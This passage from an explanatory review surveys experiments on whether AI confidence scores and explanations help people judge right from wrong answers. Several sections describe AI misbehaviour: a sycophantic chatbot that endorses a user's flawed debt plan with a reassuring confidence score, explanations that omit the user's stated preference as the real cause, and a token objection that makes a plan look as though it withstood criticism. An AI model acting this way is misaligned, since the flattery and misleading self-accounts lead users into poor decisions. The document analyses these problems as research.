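|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 83% | 77% | 82% | 89% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 52% | 55% | 52% | 57% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 1.02 |
| Correct final answers | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

None of the displays significantly improved accuracy or changed the gap between how often people accepted right and wrong answers. The d′ values calculated here from the acceptance rates are therefore not a sound basis for ranking the displays. Shading individual words made people agree with the model more overall. The other two displays made people less confident in their own answers, which resembles the general caution that some warnings produce.

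People who saw the reasoning diagram also checked fewer answers. They clicked on links for 32% of the answers, compared with 56% in the group with no display, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues worry that the diagram steered people away from independent sources. But people with the diagram searched for 34% of the wrong answers and only 16% of the right ones, so most of the searches they skipped may have been for answers that didn't need checking. Even if the diagram did help people choose which answers to check, their searches did not lead to better decisions. One participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got half the questions wrong.

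The experiment leaves open whether a finer display of an accurate signal would help. The researchers deliberately did not adjust the model's uncertainty estimates, and such estimates are often too confident about wrong answers. They also obtained the estimates in different ways. The model generated its own scores for the whole answer and for each step, while the shading was based on the probability it assigned to each word. That probability can be low because several synonyms would fit, so the shading can mark a harmless choice of words as a doubtful fact.

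### Labels on a chatbot's answers

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) first surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users. 79% said it would be important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice. Yet asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common ways users checked an answer.

People may also interpret the same score differently. In interviews with eight users, some took "85%" as the probability that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or how closely it matched its source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to, whereas someone who read 85% as a probability would still expect about one such answer in seven to be wrong.

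In the main experiment, 5,151 people each saw a screenshot of one exchange about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong. Most people also saw an indicator, such as a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), links to sources, or wording that expressed confidence or doubt.

High confidence raised the perceived accuracy of an answer from 3.62 to 3.77 out of 5. This effect is very small, since the gap between 30% and 85% confidence would have covered more than half the scale if people had taken the percentages literally. Whether the answer was right made about the same small difference, and the indicators did not affect ratings of right and wrong answers differently. The researchers assigned high and low confidence without regard to correctness, so the labels could not have helped people tell right answers from wrong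 ones. The experiment also measured people's impressions, not what they would have done with the advice.

The contrast with *Relying on the Unreliable*, where reliance ranged from almost nothing to almost everything, probably comes from what people could see. In the similar task that Rathi and colleagues used, people read many opening phrases without any answers, so they could compare the phrases and had little else to go on. Warren and colleagues showed each person a complete, fluent answer and a single label. Someone who has seen only one score can't know whether 85% is high for that chatbot. Real users see many answers but seldom learn which were right, so they lack the feedback that made the scores so useful in the betting game.

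After people rated the answer, the researchers told them whether it was right. Trust then fell by 1.42 points on average if the answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 if it was right, and the type of indicator no longer mattered. Trust fell further when a wrong answer had carried a high-confidence signal. A company that overstates its chatbot's confidence may therefore lose users' trust, but only when they discover the errors.

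### Confident predictions and reduced effort

People may make poor use of a display even when it is accurate and they understand it. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked 1,501 Americans to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, with the help of GPT-4o. The researchers corrected the model's probability that each statement was true against known answers, so that the probabilities were well calibrated. They explained this to participants, tested their understanding, and paid them for accuracy. Participants could also search the web.

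Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have achieved by following the model on every statement. When the model gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they added knowledge that it lacked. But when it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed it.

They also spent about 40% less time on statements the model was certain were true than on statements it was undecided about. They often overruled the model after this shorter look, which would have been sensible if they had accepted its answer.

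The main reason was that people trusted their own judgement too much. When they said that a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how people had combined their own impressions with the model's figure, then calculated the effect of correcting each mistake separately. Giving the model's figure its proper weight would have raised accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, while giving people's own impressions their proper weight would have raised it by 1.7. The reduced effort had only a modest effect on accuracy. These estimates depend on assumptions about how people form beliefs, but they suggest that people need to know how often they are wrong themselves, and that a clearer or more prominent score would not have solved the problem.

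The researchers used these results to design several ways of dividing the work, and tested them on a new group of people.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without the model's figures | 68.9% |
| People with the exact figure for every statement | 72.3% |
| People with one of three figures (low, middle or high) | 72.5% |
| Model decides when confident, people decide the rest without its figures | 74.7% |
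| Model decides when confident, people decide the rest with its figures | 74.9% |

Showing people the model's figures was clearly better than giving them no help, although the gain includes the value of the model's advice as well as its confidence. A rough signal with three levels worked as well as an exact one. But accuracy was highest when people were not given the cases where the model was confident, and in the remaining cases, seeing the model's figures made no detectable difference. This matches the census experiment, since people who see an uncertain score learn only that the model can't help much, and have to rely on what they already know.

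People have less to add when the model is stronger. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol. The best division of work would still assign some statements to people, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the model decide everything. That conclusion applies to checking facts, and is of little use for decisions that depend on a person's own values or for cases where the model is biased towards what the person wants to hear.

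### A model can be confident and sycophantic

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score might not help the woman with the two debts judge her repayment plan. Suppose that of every 100 people who bring a plan to her chatbot, 80 have a good plan and 20 have a bad one. The chatbot endorses every plan and displays "80% confident" each time. The score is perfectly calibrated because the chatbot is right 80% of the time, but it is the same for good and bad plans, so it doesn't help anyone tell them apart. The 20 people with bad plans receive a reassuring number along with the praise.

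An audit that checked calibration over all users would miss this bias, but checking only users with bad plans would reveal it immediately, because the chatbot would be wrong every time at a stated confidence of 80%.

The usual ways of calculating a confidence score do not remove the problem. Villavicencio and colleagues describe three: reading off the probabilities the model assigns to its words, asking the model how sure it is, and checking whether it gives consistent answers when asked repeatedly. If the woman has already said which debt she prefers to pay, her preference is part of the text the model is responding to. The score could then measure how reliably a sycophantic model agrees with her, because such a model could assign a high probability to the word "yes", report high confidence, and give the same praise ten times in a row.

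A model's answer may also shift towards the user's opinion while its confidence falls, and a low score could then help to expose the flattery. The experiments in this section cannot show which happens, because the AI never knew the user's opinion before it produced its score. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, asked GPT-4o only whether each statement was true or false. Their correction was accurate for that neutral question but might not have been if a user had added that she was fairly sure the statement was true.

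Researchers could test this by asking a model the same questions three times, with the user giving no opinion, a right opinion and a wrong opinion, and comparing the scores. Suppose the model gives "pay the loan first" a probability of 10% when the woman asks a neutral question, and 65% once she has said that she prefers it. The 65% looks like a moderate, unbiased score, and only the comparison shows that her preference raised it by 55 points. A chatbot could make this comparison automatically by removing the user's opinion from the question, recalculating the score and displaying the neutral score too.

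That would not help when a user asks about a quarrel, because her question is her own account of events and nobody can remove her point of view from it. There is also often no right answer to calibrate a confidence score against, so "80% confident that you were right to leave the party" has no clear meaning.

None of these scores would reveal an omission, either. If the chatbot explains how to make extra payments on the loan but never mentions the card's 22% interest rate, every sentence may be true and a high confidence score for each one may be justified. A display that marks doubtful claims would then leave the whole answer unmarked.

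## Do explanations reveal a model's bias?

If a lender's software rejects a loan application and shows that the applicant's gender counted against her, an employee can overrule the decision. A confidence score would not give him that chance, because it estimates how likely the decision is to be correct without showing the reasons for it. Much of the work on explainable AI, which develops ways to show how models reach their outputs, rests on the hope that people will override a bias they can see.

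An explanation can help users calibrate their trust in a biased model only if it identifies what drove the answer. The user must then recognise that factor as a bad reason and work out what the answer would have been without it. People can fail at this last step even when the explanation is accurate and the bias is obvious.

### Knowing why a system makes mistakes

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in slides of terrain, with help from an automated aid. The students first assumed that the aid was reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless someone had explained why the aid might err. That explanation made them trust and rely on the aid more, even when that was unwarranted.

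Explaining why the aid made mistakes corrected users' overreaction to a few errors when the aid was reliable, but it also led them to excuse the errors of an unreliable aid. A commuter who learns that her train app makes mistakes when platforms change at short notice may forgive yesterday's error, but she still can't tell whether today's platform is right. The explanation made users more forgiving, whereas some warnings make them more cautious in general, but it was no better at helping them tell right advice from wrong.

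### A loan model biased against women

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) gave 350 Americans a model with a known social bias. Participants saw a few details about each applicant for a small loan, along with the model's prediction, and then predicted whether the applicant would repay on time. The loans were real, but the researchers added an invented gender or university to each one and arranged the data so that women repaid late more often. One version of the model was directly biased because it used gender, while the other was indirectly biased because it used the university and marked down applicants from women's colleges.

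Some participants also saw an explanation, with a bar for each detail showing how much it pushed the prediction towards "complete" or "late". The AI was a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up a weighted score for each detail, so the bars accurately showed how it worked. Suppose an applicant's job adds 0.4 to her score, the size of the loan subtracts 0.2 and her gender subtracts 0.5. The total is −0.3, so the AI predicts "late". A participant who thinks gender shouldn't count can ignore that bar, which leaves +0.2 and changes the prediction to "complete".

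The researchers measured fairness by demographic parity, which compares how often two groups receive a favourable decision:

parity = share of women accepted / share of men accepted.

The AI accepted 40% of the women and 60% of the men, a ratio of about 0.67. US guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination.

Participants judged ten applicants, rated the AI's fairness, read a disclosure and then judged ten more. Everyone read in the disclosure that the AI had failed the 80% test. About half of those with the indirectly biased AI also saw a chart showing which universities were associated with women. The others read only that a model can discriminate through a related detail, for example by using zip codes as a stand-in for race.

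| Change caused by | Direct bias: fairness rating (1 to 5) | Direct bias: parity | Indirect bias: fairness rating (1 to 5) | Indirect bias: parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations alone | −0.89 | −0.13 | +0.11 (n.s.) | −0.10 |
| Bias disclosure, no explanations | −0.29 (n.s.) | +0.09 (n.s.) | −0.21 (n.s.) | +0.04 (n.s.) |
| Bias disclosure and university chart, no explanations | | | −0.42 | +0.06 (n.s.) |
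| Bias disclosure, with explanations | −0.01 (n.s.) | +0.09 (n.s.) | −0.43 | +0.10 |
| Bias disclosure and university chart, with explanations | | | −0.66 | +0.16 |

(n.s. = not statistically significant)

The explanations exposed the direct bias, since people who saw the bars thought the AI was much less fair than people who didn't. But the people who saw the bars also accepted women at a rate 13 percentage points lower. With the indirect bias, the bars made no significant difference to how fair people thought the AI was, and the acceptance rate for women still fell by 7 points. So people followed the bias more closely whether or not they had noticed it. Ibrahim and colleagues found that sycophancy labels lowered people's opinion of a chatbot without reliably reducing its influence, whereas here the AI's influence grew.

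Participants' comments suggest why. Some wrote that they had tried to ignore gender, but others treated the bars as information about the applicant. People who saw explanations said that applicants from women's colleges had not gone to a good college, although the researchers had chosen colleges with similar rankings. One person who had learned about the bias still wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

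The disclosures mostly repaired damage that the explanations had done. In the last row of the table, people who could see both the bars and the university chart accepted 10 percentage points more women than before, and parity improved more than twice as much as it did without the bars. But the bars had already lowered parity by 0.10. People who had the bars and both disclosures ended up only 0.03 above people who had neither bars nor disclosures, with a margin of error of about 0.07.

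Even the improvement after disclosure is less certain than it looks. Everyone received a disclosure before the second round, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of practice, or of having just been asked whether the AI was fair to both genders. On the other hand, the researchers counted "neutral" answers as agreement with the AI. Anyone who chose "neutral" because they distrusted a biased prediction was counted as following it, so the figures may understate how much people resisted.

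Lower parity also doesn't mean that people followed more wrong advice. Explanations raised the estimated accuracy of their decisions by 4 percentage points for the direct bias and 2 for the indirect one, because gender predicted repayment in the invented data. The objection to using gender is legal and moral, since US lenders may not consider it even if it is predictive. The experiment is good evidence about whether people resist a bias they consider unfair, but it provides little evidence about whether they can tell right predictions from wrong ones.

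Goyal and colleagues also describe two earlier studies that fit this pattern. Schoeffer and colleagues (2022) found that when explanations highlighted details such as gender, people thought the AI less fair and overruled it more, including when this made the outcome less fair. People again became more cautious in general, this time because of an explanation. Wang, Liang and Yin (2023) found that explanations led people to make more unfair decisions, and that this continued after the AI was gone.

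### Doctors and a biased diagnosis

Hospital clinicians know far more about chest X-rays than most people know about small loans, so they should be better able to spot a bad reason for a prediction. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They saw predictions from a standard AI for some patients and from a deliberately biased one for others. Half the clinicians also saw explanations that highlighted what the AI had picked out in the X-ray.

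| | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from no AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard AI | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard AI with explanations | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased AI with explanations | 63.9% | −9.1 |

The biased AI hurt clinicians' performance far more than the standard AI improved it. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations clearly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but still did not help clinicians recover. The explanations added only about 2 points with the biased AI and 1.5 with the standard one. If they had exposed the bias, they should have helped much more with the biased AI than with the standard one.

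The experiment still does not rule out a useful benefit from explanations. Clinicians who saw them with the biased AI remained well below their unaided accuracy, but the 95% confidence interval for the effect of adding explanations runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, and a gain of 7.2 would have undone nearly two-thirds of the harm.

Highlighting may also be a poor way to explain a bias. It shows which part of the image the model used, but the doctor still has to work out what the model detected there and whether it matters. Such explanations don't seem to add much even when the AI is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. The AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding highlighted images raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant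 further gain.

### Showing people the training data

A model often learns its bias from its training examples, so a developer could show users those examples instead of explaining each answer. In *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, Chen and Sundar (2023) described a fictitious program for recognising facial expressions to 430 people and showed them a sample of its training photographs. Every face was correctly labelled "happy" or "sad" in one version, and half the labels were wrong in the other. Some participants then saw the program classify two white and two Black faces, either all correctly or with both Black faces wrong.

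People who saw correct labels rated the training data 3.15 points more credible on a seven-point scale, and those who found the data more credible tended to trust the program more. This is sensible up to a point, because a program that learns from wrong labels will make mistakes. But correct labels don't show whether the program works equally well for everyone.

After people had seen the program fail on both Black faces, the labels no longer affected how competent they thought it was. But the labels still made people more willing to act on its judgements, by an estimated 1.4 to 1.8 points, by making the data seem more credible. This willingness was self-reported, and participants had seen only four classifications, so they may have attributed the errors to chance. Still, a display meant to help people judge the program seems to have made some of them more willing to rely on it, even after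 it had shown an obvious racial bias.

The training data in that experiment gave no sign of the racial bias, but it did in three later experiments that Chen and Sundar ran with Eunchae Jang. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* reports that the researchers showed 769 people sets of photographs. In some, for example, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black, and in others every face was white. Most participants noticed no bias until they saw the program perform worse for one group. The paper on these experiments, *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), adds that Black participants perceived more bias when all the unhappy faces were Black. The people a bias harms may therefore be the most likely to notice it, but they are often not the ones using the system.

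Companies can also choose what to display. *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024), an experiment with 597 people, found that signs of racial diversity in the training data or among its labellers were associated with higher expectations of fairness and more trust. A company could gain that trust by showing a diverse set of photographs, whether or not its program treats people equally.

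### When a language model explains itself

The bars in the loan experiment accurately described how the AI worked, but a language model's explanation may be inaccurate because the model generates it as text, just as it generates the answer. A sycophantic chatbot that endorses a user's plan is unlikely to list "you said you preferred it" among its reasons, even if that preference caused the endorsement.

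In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) use "explanation" to mean the supporting details a model gives for its answer, whether or not they reflect how it reached that answer. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT for questions such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. The participants took contradictions as a sign of unreliability and looked for sources. The researchers then tested the effects of contradictions and sources in an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. They varied whether Theta's answers were correct, included an explanation, and included links to sources.

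Explanations made people rely more on Theta whether it was right or wrong. They also made people more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, which might have exposed an error.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation on questions that people could not easily check. The participants were high school graduates, in five groups of 25. Each person judged eight AI answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Four of the eight answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

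One group saw only the answer. A second saw the model's reasoning trace, which is the text it generates before answering. A third saw a summary of that trace, which is what most large AI companies show their users. A fourth saw arguments for the answer, and a fifth saw arguments for and against it. A different model wrote the arguments for these last two groups after the answer had been given.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | Discrimination, d′ |
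|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 54% | 0.16 |
| Arguments for it | 74% | 58% | 58% | 0.44 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 56% | 0.39 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 60% | 0.57 |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 60% | 0.54 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones (measured by d′) with any kind of explanation than with none. Those who saw the full reasoning trace did about as well as those who saw a two-sided explanation. False trust, which the paper defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest in the group with no explanation (47%, against 41% for the two-sided group). The paper concludes that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but its figures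 don't support so sharp a contrast.

The differences are also too uncertain to rank the explanations. Each percentage for wrong answers is based on about 100 judgements, so the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 14 points. Only the arguments in favour raised acceptance of wrong answers, and that 4-point increase could easily be due to chance.

People said that the arguments in favour helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, more often than for any other kind of explanation. But a different model wrote those arguments after the answer had been produced, so they could not have recorded how it was reached. The reasoning traces, which at least came from the model that answered, had the lowest rate, at 57%.

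People accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful. But they judged answers correctly less often when they found the trace helpful (56% of the time, versus 67%). This shows that feeling one has understood an answer is a poor guide to whether it is right. It doesn't show that confusion improves judgement, because the unhelpful traces may have belonged to answers that were easier to reject.

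### Why an explanation can persuade without informing

An explanation is also an argument for the answer, and a fluent model can write a convincing argument for a wrong answer. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and writes a convincing explanation for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. A convincing explanation should then raise a user's confidence in the answer from 70% to only about 71%, because it multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If she becomes 85% sure, the explanation has misled her, even if every sentence in it is true.

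Now suppose she can check the explanations, and she finds a flaw in half of those for wrong answers but only 5% of those for right ones. Her confidence in an answer should rise to 82% if she finds no flaw and fall to 19% if she finds one. The explanation is now useful because she can test it, but she will do so only if testing takes little effort. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, whom Palod and colleagues cite, similarly argue that explanations help people decide well mainly when they make an answer easier to verify.

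People's inability to check the model's answers explains much of the evidence. Participants in the loan experiment could see that gender had counted against an applicant, but they couldn't check whether she would repay. The bars therefore gave them a reason to agree but little to test that reason against. Clinicians could see which part of an X-ray the AI had used, but they still had to make the diagnosis themselves. The students who were looking for soldiers learned why the aid might make mistakes, but not whether there was a soldier in the next slide.

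### Sources, contradictions and two-sided explanations

People still hopeful about explanations can reply that these experiments tested poor ones, and that a good explanation would give users something to check. Kim and colleagues provide the best support for this. Links to sources made people rely more on Theta's right answers and less on its wrong ones, so the links helped people tell the two apart instead of just making them more cautious or more confident. Explanations increased reliance on right answers more than sources did, but they also increased reliance on wrong ones.

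People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or missing. Anyone can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject, so this check is easy. The evidence is weaker than for sources, because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so people might have doubted those three answers for other reasons.

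Both kinds of check depend on what the model produces. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that AI search engines often give inaccurate sources or make statements their sources don't support. A user may also take a link as a sign of quality without opening it. A model that contradicts itself less often will also give users fewer clues to its errors, unless its accuracy improves to the same degree.

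Two-sided explanations might help by showing people where to look for a possible mistake. This should most help people who think they could solve a problem given more time. In the exam experiment, that group judged 64% of answers correctly when they saw both sides, compared with 47% when they saw only the answer. People who said they already knew the answer did worse with both sides, judging 62% correctly, compared with 80% with the answer alone. The groups were small, but a weak argument against a right answer could plausibly confuse someone who would otherwise have judged it correctly.

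For the woman with the two debts, a one-sided explanation might be that the loan is her larger debt and that steady payments will build a good habit. Both points are true, but neither would help her notice the mistake in her plan. An explanation that also had to cover the case against her plan would probably include the card's much higher interest rate, which she could check in a minute. She could do this without knowing that the chatbot was sycophantic or estimating how sycophantic it was.

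This depends on the chatbot making a real case against her plan. A sycophantic model could offer a weak objection, such as that she might miss having spare cash, making the plan look as though it had survived criticism. The exam problems did not involve a user's own plans or opinions, so the experiment can't show how often this would happen. Putting the opposite plan to the chatbot in a new conversation would help here too.
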